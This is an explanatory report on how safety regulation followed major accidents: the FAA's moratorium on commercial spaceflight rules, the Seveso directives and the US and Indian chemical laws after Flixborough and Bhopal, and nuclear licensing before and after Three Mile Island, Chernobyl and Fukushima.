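The U.S. *Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004* allowed the Secretary of Transportation, acting through the FAA, to regulate vehicle design and operation to protect the people on board. For eight years, however, its rules could only restrict or prohibit "design features or operating practices" that had already "resulted in a serious or fatal injury" on a commercial flight, or had contributed to an unplanned event that "posed a high risk" of one. Each rule had to describe the event that justified it. The FAA kept its full power to protect people on the ground. Passengers had to consent in writing after the company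 told them that the government had not certified the vehicle as safe.

The act's stated aim was to avoid rules that would "stifle technology development" while the industry was young, and to tighten regulation as the public came to expect more safety. UPI (2004) reported that most aerospace experts thought airline-style regulation would kill the industry, because the technology was too experimental to predict what would work. This argument is serious because a rule based on one early design might exclude a safer one, and regulators had almost no flights to learn from.

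Representative James Oberstar of Minnesota, in *Comments on the House Floor upon Introducing a Bill* (2005), objected that the act was "the codification" of the "Tombstone Mentality", the FAA's tendency to wait for a disaster before acting. He pointed out that federal regulation of aircraft since the 1920s had not prevented the development of the jet airliner. He overstated the case when he said that the FAA could act only after people had died, since a serious injury or a dangerous near-miss would also allow it to act. But he was right that the FAA could not require even a cheap and obvious precaution in advance. His own bill, which did not pass, would have required minimum standards that took account of the "inherently risky nature of human space flight".

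Congress has since extended the moratorium, which the industry calls a "learning period", first to 2015, then to 2023, and then in shorter steps. One extension came in a stopgap funding law, as SpaceRef noted in *FAA Extends Safety Regulations “Learning Period” for Commercial Human Spaceflight* (2023). The latest, in the defence act of December 2024, moved the end to 1 January 2028. The copy of the federal code in PolicyRisk's *National and Commercial Space Programs* still had that date in May 2026.

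By 2023 the FAA wanted the moratorium to end. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) describes the dispute. A SpaceX executive argued that premature rules could freeze the industry at an early stage, and the FAA's industry advisory committee thought flights might not be routine enough to regulate for decades. The RAND Corporation, which studied the question at Congress's direction, recommended letting the moratorium lapse. It did not find that the moratorium had helped companies develop voluntary safety standards, one of its intended benefits. The FAA suspected that companies had less reason to write such standards without rules.

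The flight record is inconclusive. By May 2025, no passenger had died on an American commercial spaceflight, but there had been only 51 such missions. One of the 36 suborbital launches had ended in a fatal accident, whereas American airlines have fewer than 0.15 accidents per 100,000 scheduled flights. None of the orbital flights had a fatal accident. But companies that carry NASA's astronauts must show that their design has no more than a 1-in-270 chance of losing the crew, a standard that NASA could impose as a customer and the regulator could not.

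In October 2014 Virgin Galactic's suborbital spacecraft SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight over California, killing the co-pilot and injuring the pilot. The crash is the only event so far to meet the act's conditions for a new rule. The FAA could have issued one but did not, and the NTSB, which led the investigation, did not recommend one.

Even if Congress lets the moratorium expire, the FAA cannot propose broader rules before 1 January 2028. In 2023, the agency expected to need about five years from its first formal consultation with the industry to a final rule.

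## Chemical plants after Flixborough, Seveso and Bhopal

An accident at a chemical plant can kill people outside it who do not know what it makes. In the early 1970s each European country had its own rules for such plants, and not all of them required the owner to report what might go wrong. Three accidents between 1974 and 1984 changed the law in Europe, the United States and India. The European law is named after the accident at Seveso, which caused no immediate deaths.

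### Flixborough

The Nypro works at Flixborough, in eastern England, made the raw material for nylon. In March 1974 its engineers found a long crack in one of a row of reactors, took the reactor out and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. The works engineer had left and the company had not yet replaced him. The official inquiry, published as *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), found that nobody at Nypro realised the pipe posed a design problem, so nobody studied its design properly or tested its strength.

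On Saturday 1 June the pipe burst. Hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, escaped under pressure, formed a cloud and exploded. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. On a weekday, many more people would have died.

A 1928 law required a licence from the local authority to store dangerous liquids. Nypro was storing more than 430,000 gallons at Flixborough but held licences for only 8,500. The inquiry found that the missing licences had not affected the explosion, but it called such a licensing system "clearly useless".

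Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act grew out of a 1972 committee report and was already before Parliament when the Flixborough plant exploded. It became law two months later, on 31 July 1974. The response to Flixborough itself was slower. On 27 June 1974 the government announced a committee of experts on large hazardous plants, which began work the following January. In May 1975 an MP asked when its advice would be available (Hansard, 1975). The committee's work led to regulations that made owners notify the authorities of large stocks of dangerous substances, but these took effect only in January 1983, more than eight years after the explosion. Turney, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, credits the explosion with a "step change" in how firms designed and ran hazardous plants and how governments regulated them.

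### Seveso

Around midday on 10 July 1976, a reactor making trichlorophenol, a herbicide ingredient, overheated at the ICMESA plant in Meda, north of Milan. The plant belonged to the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. A safety disc burst and released a cloud containing dioxin, a by-product that scientists then ranked among the most poisonous man-made chemicals. The cloud settled on a populated strip about six kilometres long, and the neighbouring town of Seveso was the worst affected.

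The next day the plant's managers told the authorities about a "cloud of herbicide". Ten days passed before the firm confirmed that it contained dioxin. By then children had skin sores and animals were dying. The remains of 80,000 animals now lie under a park on the site, according to Allen's retrospective on the accident. Wettig and Porter (1999) report in *The Seveso II Directive* that the authorities moved more than 600 people out of their homes and that doctors treated as many as 2,000 for dioxin poisoning. Many people feared that babies would be born malformed. Studies in the early 1990s found more cases of some rare cancers but no firm evidence of a general increase in cancer.

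Chemical companies already knew that this process was dangerous. *Seveso*, by De Marchi, Funtowicz and Ravetz, lists five earlier accidents with trichlorophenol in four countries between 1949 and 1968. After its own accident, Dow Chemical enclosed its new reactor in a second vessel to catch any leak. De Marchi and colleagues think such a vessel at ICMESA would probably have prevented the disaster. The earlier accidents had made workers ill, and none had led to a European law.

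### How the first directive worked

Accounts differ on which accident led to the European law. The think tank IEEP's *Major accident hazards* (2022) says that Seveso prompted the European Community to legislate. Wettig and Porter name Flixborough as well, and De Marchi and colleagues date the first urgent talks to the months after Flixborough. Two more chemical accidents, in the Netherlands and southern Italy, occurred between Flixborough and Seveso. The talks also had a commercial motive. Firms in countries with laxer safety rules had lower costs, and the Community existed largely to remove such differences between its members' markets.

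The proposal, the European Commission's *Major accident hazards of certain industrial activities* (1979), went to the member states' ministers in July 1979, and they adopted it in June 1982. It was a directive, which binds governments to pass national laws with the same effect. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive on the major-accident hazards of certain industrial activities* (1982) imposed duties in stages:

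- **All plants of the listed kinds.** The manufacturer had to identify the major hazards, take the necessary precautions, train the workers, and be able to prove all this to an inspector at any time.
- **Plants above a threshold.** The directive listed dangerous substances and set a quantity for each. A manufacturer with more than that had to send the authorities a notification, in effect a safety report. It described the substances, the process, the conditions in which a major accident could occur, the precautions and the plan for an emergency on site. Installations of one firm less than 500 metres apart counted together.
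- **The authorities.** They had to examine the notification, arrange inspections or other checks, and make sure that somebody drew up an emergency plan for the surrounding area.
- **The neighbours.** Governments had to ensure that people whom an accident might harm knew about the safety measures and how to behave if one happened.
- **After an accident.** The manufacturer had to inform the authorities at once. Governments reported major accidents to the Commission, which kept a register of causes and lessons.

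The notification requirement was weaker than prior approval, because the owner of a new plant had to send the notification "a reasonable length of time" before starting up but did not have to wait for anyone to accept it. Existing plants had until July 1989 to supply the full information.

The duty to inform neighbours was new in Europe, where previously only workers might have had such a right. It met strong resistance, and governments were slow to carry it out. It was the part of the directive that best fitted what had gone wrong at Seveso, where neither residents nor local authorities had suspected that the plant was dangerous. In *A moral paradox*, a later part of their chapter, De Marchi and colleagues imagine the same explosion with the directive already in force. They expect that the authorities would have identified the dioxin sooner and moved people out faster, which would have reduced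 their exposure, but that the fear and stigma would have been much the same.

### Sandoz, Enschede and Toulouse

In November 1986 a fire broke out in a Sandoz warehouse near Basel. The water that firefighters sprayed on it carried mercury and pesticides into the Rhine and killed half a million fish. The European Community amended the Seveso directive in March 1987 and again in November 1988. Wettig and Porter connect both amendments to Bhopal and Sandoz, but the first came so soon after the fire that work on it had probably begun earlier. The directive had already required ministers to review its lists of substances by January 1986. The 1987 amendment lowered some thresholds. The 1988 amendment extended the directive to more kinds of storage, closing a gap that the Sandoz fire had exposed, and required governments to inform people living nearby without being asked.

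A second directive, Seveso II, replaced the first in December 1996. It followed requests from member states and the European Parliament for a general review, not a single accident. The accident register had also shown, according to Wettig and Porter, that management failures contributed to more than 90 percent of the accidents in the EU since 1982. Seveso II therefore required a written accident-prevention policy from every site it covered, and a safety management system from sites with larger quantities of dangerous substances. For chlorine, the first requirement applied from 10 tonnes and the second from 25. The directive also required governments to consider accident hazards when planning land use near the sites. Wettig and Porter read the directive as obliging the authority to actively decide whether to allow or prohibit a plant, which comes close to prior approval.

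In January 2000 a dam burst at Baia Mare in Romania and spilled cyanide into rivers that feed the Danube. In May a fireworks depot exploded in a residential district of Enschede in the Netherlands, killing 23 people. In September 2001 an explosion of ammonium nitrate at the AZF fertiliser plant in Toulouse killed 31. After these accidents, the amendment of December 2003 extended the rules to mining operations, fireworks sites and stores of ammonium nitrate, as *Mining waste shapes the landscape* explains.

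Widening the law's scope was a sensible response to Baia Mare and Enschede. When the European Commission proposed the changes, it noted that neither site had met the conditions for Seveso II to apply. But the Toulouse plant had been fully subject to the directive, and a wider scope does little about explosions at plants already covered. France addressed that problem more directly with a July 2003 law that lets the authorities restrict building around the most hazardous sites and, in the worst places, buy people's homes.

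### What the accident register can show

The European Commission called Seveso II "instrumental in reducing the likelihood and consequences of chemical accidents", a firmer claim than the accident register can support. The Commission made the claim when it proposed a third version of the directive, which ministers and the European Parliament adopted in 2012. At the time of the proposal, the law covered about 10,000 sites.

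No comparable count exists for the years before the first directive, because nobody had to report accidents to the Commission. The register held some 130 major accidents after about a decade, which Wettig and Porter attribute to the strict reporting rules. A rise in the count could therefore reflect better reporting. Each amendment also brought in different sites, and every member state had to apply the directive, so there was no similar group of countries without it to compare against. Companies were also improving their methods for their own reasons, including what engineers had learned from Flixborough. *Understanding disaster risk*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes chemical accidents as "still a relatively frequent occurrence" in industrial countries.

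The register is better evidence about causes. A government that sees one or two major accidents in a decade cannot tell whether bad luck or a common fault caused them, but the pooled reports showed the management failures that Seveso II then addressed.

### Bhopal

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India. The reaction heated the liquid until it escaped as a poisonous gas and spread over the city. The refrigeration system for cooling the tank was switched off, the flare for burning off escaping gas was out of service, and the scrubber for neutralising the gas did not stop the release.

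Nobody knows how many people died at Bhopal. *Restoring reason* (Jasanoff, 2009) gives an estimate of up to 3,500 deaths from the immediate effects and as many as 150,000 permanent injuries. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths. In 2010 the Indian government put the figure at 5,295 when it asked the Supreme Court to increase the victims' compensation. Amnesty International's 2004 report *Clouds of Injustice* estimated that more than 7,000 people died within days and another 15,000 in the following years. The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and partly because, in the chaos, officials did not record many of the victims or their injuries.

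### The American laws

Bhopal was an American company's disaster, but it happened in India. Americans came to see the risk as a domestic one after a leak at Institute, West Virginia, where Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate. The company had stopped production there after Bhopal and resumed it after improving the safety equipment. On 11 August 1985 a different chemical escaped, sending more than a hundred people to hospital but killing nobody.

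Officials knew little about how often such accidents happened. Weinstein's *Preliminary Reflections on the Law's Reaction to Disasters* cites a government report from that October, which counted 6,928 toxic chemical accidents in the United States over five years and 135 deaths. In November the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a list of 403 chemicals that could be dangerous in a plant accident and told local officials how to look for them.

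Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986. The act required companies to tell state and local bodies which hazardous chemicals they held and to report dangerous leaks immediately. Local committees of officials, firms and residents had to write emergency plans. Many manufacturers also had to publish their yearly emissions of toxic chemicals.

Much of this had already been proposed. Unions and environmental groups had campaigned for a right to know since the 1970s, and New Jersey had passed such a law in 1983. Roush (1994), in *Catastrophe and Control*, argues that disasters like Bhopal teach ordinary people how dangerous technologies work and who controls them, and that people then use this knowledge to demand a say. The act fits his argument well, but it only required companies to disclose hazards, not reduce them. The yearly figures mainly cover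 routine pollution, so the people of Bhopal would have learned little about the tank from them.

US rules for running chemical plants safely came later, after two explosions in Texas. In October 1989 an explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena killed 23 workers, and in July 1990 an explosion at another plant killed 17. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, proposed a rule that month. In November Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require both OSHA and the EPA to write rules on chemical accidents. It also created a board to investigate such accidents, modelled on the one for air crashes, but the board did not open until 1998.

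OSHA's process-safety rule of 1992 applies to plants that hold more than set quantities of certain chemicals. Their operators must analyse what could go wrong in each process, write down operating procedures, maintain critical equipment and investigate near-misses. They must also review the effect on safety before altering a process, which might well have caught the flaw in Nypro's temporary pipe. The EPA's risk-management rule of 1996 added requirements to protect people nearby. A company has to estimate how far its worst possible release would reach, list its accidents over the past five years and send the EPA a plan. Neither rule requires a company to get approval before it starts a plant.

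In August 1999, less than two months after those plans were due, Congress restricted public access to the worst-case estimates because security officials feared terrorists would use them. A later administration weakened the rule in other ways.

### India's response

In 1985 the Indian government took over the sole right to represent the victims, and in 1989 it settled with Union Carbide for $470 million. The Environment (Protection) Act of 1986 gave the central government wide powers over hazardous substances, and a 1987 amendment to the Factories Act required owners of hazardous plants to disclose the dangers to workers and neighbours. Rules issued in November 1989 closely resembled the Seveso directive, with thresholds, notifications, safety reports and emergency plans for both the site and the surrounding area.

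India has enforced these laws poorly. The Supreme Court revived the criminal charges against the company in 1991, though Jasanoff writes that the settlement ended the criminal case for good. In 2010 a court in Bhopal sentenced seven former Indian officials of the company to two years in prison for negligence and released them on bail. Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's chief executive in 1984, never stood trial. In May 2020 styrene gas leaked at night from the LG Polymers plant in Visakhapatnam and killed twelve people. The company had admitted a year earlier to operating without the required environmental clearance.

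India thus had a European-style statute within five years of Bhopal, before the United States had its risk-management rule. The table measures each regulatory lag to the date when the main duties took effect.

| Accident | Rule | Main duties in effect | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flixborough, 1974 | British notification regulations | January 1983 | 8½ years |
| Seveso, 1976 | First Seveso directive, national laws | January 1984 | 7½ years |
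| Seveso, 1976 | The same, full reports from existing plants | July 1989 | 13 years |
| Sandoz, 1986 | Second amendment | June 1990 | 3½ years |
| Enschede, 2000 | 2003 amendment | July 2005 | 5 years |
| Toulouse, 2001 | 2003 amendment | July 2005 | almost 4 years |
| Bhopal, 1984 | US right-to-know act | May 1987 | 2½ years |
| Bhopal, 1984 | OSHA process-safety rule | May 1992 | 7½ years |
| Bhopal, 1984 | EPA risk-management rule | June 1999 | 14½ years |
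| Bhopal, 1984 | Indian hazardous-chemicals rules | November 1989 | 5 years |

The American right-to-know act was the fastest because companies mostly had to report what they already knew. A rule that makes thousands of plants analyse their own hazards takes longer to write and to obey. A longer lag also makes it harder to credit a rule to one accident. By 1999 Bhopal, Institute and the explosions in Texas had all contributed to the risk-management rule, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

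### Why Seveso changed the law and the warnings at Bhopal did not

Plenty of warnings preceded the Bhopal disaster. A leak of phosgene, another poisonous gas, killed a worker at the plant in December 1981. In May 1982 Union Carbide inspectors from the United States reported serious hazards, including the possibility of a large toxic release. That autumn a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, began publishing articles that predicted a catastrophe. The state's labour minister told the assembly that the city was in no danger.

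Seveso caused no immediate deaths, but it visibly harmed people outside the plant, who could not avoid the danger by changing jobs. It also involved dioxin, which many people knew as a contaminant of Agent Orange, the defoliant American forces had used in Vietnam. Like radiation, dioxin was invisible and seemed to threaten unborn children. De Marchi and colleagues make the dread it caused central to their explanation, and that dread helps explain why Seveso mattered more than the earlier accidents with the same chemical.

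Mitchell observes in *Signposts on the road to recovery* that successful disaster laws usually pass within weeks or months, while the losses are fresh. The Seveso directive took six years to negotiate, and dread alone is unlikely to have sustained the work that long. The common market gave the Commission a reason to keep working on the problem after the public had moved on. Mitchell also counted stories in nine American newspapers from 1988 to early 1994 and found 293 about Bhopal and two about Seveso. American coverage from a decade later is a poor measure of European alarm in 1976, but the counts suggest that a law can outlast the fame of the accident behind it.

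The early leaks at Bhopal mostly harmed workers, as the trichlorophenol accidents before Seveso had. The warnings did not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, which requires the public and the government to learn of the danger together. The company held the inspectors' report, and Keswani's articles appeared in a small Hindi weekly. The state government wanted the plant's jobs, and no official body had both the duty and the expertise to judge whether Keswani was right.

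The failure looks simpler in hindsight than it was, because inspectors find serious hazards at many plants that never have a disaster, and a government that closed all of them would close a large part of the industry. But the government could have acted on the warnings without closing the plant. The directive that European ministers adopted in June 1982, a month after the inspectors visited Bhopal, would have required a plant with large stocks of a listed poison to describe how a major accident could happen, and the authorities to plan for one. In Bhopal many people ran from the gas, which made them breathe more of it, and nobody had told them that a wet cloth over the face might help.

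## Nuclear power before and after its three big accidents

American law required a licence for a commercial nuclear reactor before any company had built one, whereas chemical companies ran dangerous plants for generations before governments asked them for safety reports. The nuclear industry already had regulators when the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima happened, and the accidents mostly led to changes in existing rules.

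### American licensing before any accident

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put American reactors under a government body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1947 the AEC set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee of scientists, under the physicist Edward Teller, to judge the dangers of planned reactors. With almost no accidents to study, the committee supposed that a reactor had lost its radioactive contents and asked how far away people would have to live. Its rule of thumb, from 1950, was

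R = 0.01 × √P

where R is the radius in miles of the area without residents and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A research reactor of 1,000 kilowatts needed about a third of a mile. A large modern power reactor of 3 million kilowatts would need more than seventeen miles, or some 940 square miles of empty land. General Electric found a way round the rule when it proposed to enclose a test reactor in New York State in a gas-tight steel sphere. Containment of some kind then became standard for American power reactors.

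The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors. A company needed a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, which was stricter prior approval than European chemical plants faced thirty years later. But the act also required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage nuclear power. *History*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later replaced the AEC, describes the AEC as trying to protect the public without holding back the industry's growth. *Three Mile Island*, Samuel Walker's history of the 1979 accident, calls the duties to promote and to regulate nuclear power "in many respects inseparable yet incompatible".

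The conflict showed in 1956, when a group of utilities wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers wrote that nobody yet knew enough to be sure it could run safely there. The AEC issued the construction permit anyway and at first withheld the advisers' letter. In 1957 Congress required the advisers to review every application for a power reactor and publish their report. Unions sued over the Detroit permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961 because the AEC could still settle the safety questions before it licensed the reactor to operate. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

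That change came in a law whose main subject was insurance. Insurers would cover a reactor for only about $60 million, and manufacturers and utilities would not build without more. The AEC had Brookhaven National Laboratory estimate what a major accident might do, and the study, WASH-740, appeared in March 1957. Its worst case was a mid-sized reactor thirty miles from a city, with failed containment, unfavourable weather and half of the radioactive fission products escaping from the core. About 3,400 people would die, 43,000 would be injured or fall ill, and property damage would reach $7 billion. The experts Brookhaven consulted could do little more than guess at the chance of a major accident, which they put at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year.

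In September 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. It required reactor owners to buy all the private insurance they could get, committed the government to pay up to $500 million more, and capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. The cap was 8 percent of the property damage forecast for the worst case, and that forecast had helped to pass the act. The act's defenders could argue that victims were better off with a guaranteed fund than with a claim against a bankrupt utility. Congress meant the act to last ten years but has repeatedly extended it.

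The next big reform, splitting up the AEC, did not follow an accident either. By the early 1970s critics thought the AEC was too lenient and the industry thought it was too demanding. In June 1973 President Nixon proposed splitting it, mainly to reorganise energy research during an energy crisis. Walker recounts that utilities hoped a separate regulator would license plants faster, critics hoped it would be tougher, and the AEC's own chairman supported the change. The House approved it by 355 votes to 24. The Senate's version would have paid citizens' groups to contest licence applications, but the bill's main backer in the House had that provision removed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975 with no duty to promote nuclear power.

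### Britain after the Windscale fire

Britain had no nuclear licensing law in October 1957, when a fire broke out in one of the two reactors at Windscale, in north-west England. The reactors made plutonium for bombs. The fire released radioactive iodine, and the authorities poured away milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. Nobody died at the time, though a later estimate put the resulting cancers at about 240.

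Within two years of the fire, the UK Parliament passed the *Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959*, which required operators to obtain a licence for each site. The fire's role in this is less clear. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* says that the fire led to the act and to the inspectorate that enforced it. The same magazine's *UKAEA's first 50 years* says that an independent inspectorate had already been proposed and that the fire hastened it. The second account is more plausible, because the electricity boards were already building Britain's first commercial nuclear stations and someone would have to approve them.

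The act also exempted the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that owned Windscale, so the site of the fire did not need a licence until a new company took it over in 1971.

### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, at the second reactor on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened as it should have but then failed to close. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the operators thought the valve had closed because of a light in the control room, which showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

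Emergency pumps started automatically, and they would have prevented the damage even with the valve stuck open. But steam forming elsewhere in the system was raising the water level in one tank, and the operators, who had learned to fear overfilling, cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Over a hundred alarms sounded, and the printer recording them fell more than an hour and a half behind. Water no longer covered much of the core, which overheated and partly melted.

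Almost all the radioactive iodine at Three Mile Island stayed inside the plant. Any harm to health was "too small to measure", according to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), so the accident counts as a disaster only because of its cost. The commission that investigated it put that cost at $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the plant could be repaired, but the damaged reactor never ran again.

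Operators had made the same mistake before. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. They were lucky that the reactor was at 9 percent power, and they closed a backup valve after about twenty minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that at full power, damage to the fuel would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable". An NRC official warned of such a mistake in January 1978, and an engineer at another utility sent his own analysis to the manufacturer and the NRC. Nobody passed the lesson on to the people who ran the other reactors.

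The NRC could also have expected the accident from its own studies. Its reviewers concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, the worst leak designers could think of. WASH-1400, a study commissioned by the AEC, found in 1974 that small leaks were much more likely and could end just as badly. The Kemeny Commission concluded from the study's figures that an accident like this one should have been expected within the 400 reactor-years American plants had run by the time it happened. Regulators who write rules before any accident have to choose which accidents to guard against, and the NRC had put too much effort into a dramatic and unlikely one.

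Kemeny's commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. President Carter kept the five and gave the chairman more power. The NRC issued no new operating licences for almost a year, then drew up a long action plan in 1980 that required better training, clearer control rooms and new emergency procedures. It also put resident inspectors at every plant. A new office analysed reports of minor failures from all reactors, which addressed what had gone wrong after Davis-Besse.

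An emergency planning rule gave local governments something close to a veto over nuclear plants, an effect its drafters may not have foreseen. From 1980, a plant could not run without a workable plan to protect people within about ten miles, and local governments had to help carry it out. On Long Island, the county refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant, which cost more than $5 billion and never ran commercially.

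### An inspectorate owned by the industry

Without waiting for the NRC, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta in December 1979. INPO sends teams of experienced operators to each plant for a week or two, grades what they find and shares reports of equipment failures among its members. It has no legal power, but it gives its grades to the chief executives when they meet, and the industry's mutual insurer takes them into account. The executives had a selfish reason to accept this, because they had just seen one badly run plant turn the public against the whole industry.

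INPO keeps its reports confidential, which may make plant staff franker but stops outsiders from judging how well INPO works. Events at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, suggest it needed the regulator's backing. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much result. In 1987 the NRC found operators asleep on duty and shut the plant. INPO then told the utility's directors that their managers had failed, and the top executives left.

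### Whether the accident ended American reactor orders

Hultman and Koomey (2013) argue that the American nuclear industry began to decline before Three Mile Island, and point out that 40 percent of reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Orders for new reactors fell from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Many people believe instead that the rules introduced after the accident caused the decline. If so, the case would be a strong warning against regulating in a crisis.

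Koomey and Hultman's 2011 blog post, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...*, discusses other causes at more length. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7 percent a year until the oil shock of 1973, then slowed to about 3 percent later in the 1970s. Utilities normally keep 15 to 20 percent more capacity than their customers need at the busiest hour. By 1975 they had 35 percent more, and in 1984 still at least 30 percent. Interest rates reached about 20 percent around 1980, which was ruinous for plants that took a decade to build. A 1978 law also opened the market to independent power producers. The public had other reasons to distrust the industry, including a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

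This argument is convincing about new orders, which had almost stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island. It is less convincing about the plants under construction in 1979. Sixty percent of the cancellations came after the accident, and Koomey and Hultman accept that the new rules delayed some plants and raised their cost, though they doubt anyone will ever know by how much. Their argument also doesn't show that regulation in general was blameless, since Time magazine attributed part of the rise in building costs to rules from before the accident.

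### Chernobyl and the international rules

Early on 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were running a safety test on a reactor that they had brought into an unstable state. When they pressed the shutdown button, graphite sections at the ends of the control rods briefly increased the reaction that the rods were meant to stop. The reactor exploded and burned for days. About thirty people died within three months, and the World Health Organization estimated that the accident would eventually cause about 9,000 cancer deaths, though AI Impacts notes that this figure is disputed.

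Chernobyl, too, came after a warning. In 1983, engineers starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina, in Lithuania, saw the control rods cause the same kind of power surge. The designers told other plants and promised changes, but most of the changes were never made.

The Soviet government said nothing in public for two days. It made a short announcement on the evening of 28 April, after a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected radioactive dust. In September, five months after the explosion, member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a government to tell other countries at once about a radioactive release that could affect them, and to say where and when it happened and how it is likely to develop. It came into force that October. The other convention sets out how governments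 ask for help and offer it.

Governments could move this fast partly because the texts were nearly ready. The IAEA had published non-binding guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The fallout also gave every country in Europe a stake in the matter. The notification rules would require nothing of a government unless it had an accident, and the Soviet leaders had good reason to sign because their silence had embarrassed them.

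Countries found it much harder to agree on rules for building and running reactors, because such rules would let foreigners judge their plants. The Convention on Nuclear Safety dates from 1994. It owes as much to the collapse of the Soviet bloc as to Chernobyl, because the collapse left Western governments worrying about old reactors in poor countries. Each member must keep its regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. Every three years it must report on its safety measures to the other members, who can question it but not punish it.

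Operators organised more quickly than governments. In May 1989, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. WANO copied INPO's system of visits by experts from other plants and brought Soviet and Western operators into each other's control rooms during the Cold War.

Some countries gave up nuclear power. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, and the country closed all its plants. The Soviet Union kept running its other Chernobyl-type reactors but modified them to make them more stable.

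### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off north-eastern Japan cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The emergency generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami of about fourteen metres flooded most of them. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had designed for a wave of about six metres. Without power the operators could not keep the reactors cool, and three melted down. The earthquake and tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people along the coast. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but the stress and disruption of the evacuation contributed to more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, put the accident's cost at $170 billion or more.

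In 2002 a government panel said that a great tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off the Fukushima coast. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used the panel's assumptions to calculate a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Their managers asked an engineering society to study the question further and built no new defences in the meantime. In 2009 a geologist told a regulatory panel that a huge tsunami had struck the region in the year 869. TEPCO gave the regulator its 2008 figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck.

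Japanese courts have disagreed about how much TEPCO's managers should have foreseen. Criminal courts acquitted the company's former executives, finding that the 2002 forecast was not reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2025. Without shutting the plant, TEPCO could have installed watertight doors or put a generator on higher ground, either of which would have cost little compared with a new sea wall.

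At the time of the Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement the United States had ended in 1975. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the disaster "man-made" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. In September 2012 the government opened a more independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority. Its standards of July 2013 applied to existing reactors, which could restart only with its approval. Japan had no reactor running for almost two years. The reform also limited reactors' working lives, normally to forty years with one extension of twenty, but parliament loosened the limit in 2023.

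An NRC task force reported in July 2011 that American plants were safe enough to keep running, and made twelve main recommendations. The table shows what happened to five of its proposals.

| Proposal | What the NRC did |
|---|---|
| Equipment and plans to keep fuel cool through a long power loss | Ordered in March 2012, made a general rule in 2019 |
| Gauges for the water level in pools of used fuel | Ordered in March 2012, made a general rule in 2019 |
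| Stronger vents on reactors like those at Fukushima | Ordered in 2012, strengthened in 2013, without the filters that NRC staff wanted |
| New estimates of earthquake and flood risks, with upgrades where needed | Required the estimates, decided on upgrades plant by plant |
| One coherent set of rules for accidents worse than the plant's design allows for | Declined in 2014 |

The staff's draft of the 2019 rule would have made owners protect the emergency equipment against floods and earthquakes as severe as the new estimates, but the commissioners removed that requirement by three votes to two. The majority thought the NRC could deal with each plant separately. The minority replied that the central lesson of Fukushima was to prepare for the flood that current science predicts.

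European governments ran "stress tests" on their reactors, in which operators calculated how each plant would cope with extreme earthquakes, floods and the loss of power and cooling, and experts from other countries reviewed the results. The tests found something to improve at almost every plant, and the European Commission estimated that the improvements would cost €10 billion to €25 billion in total. The findings were not binding, but a 2014 directive required countries to take part in similar reviews regularly. Switzerland proposed amending the 1994 convention so that old plants would have to meet newer safety aims. The United States and Russia opposed the amendment, and the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead in 2015.

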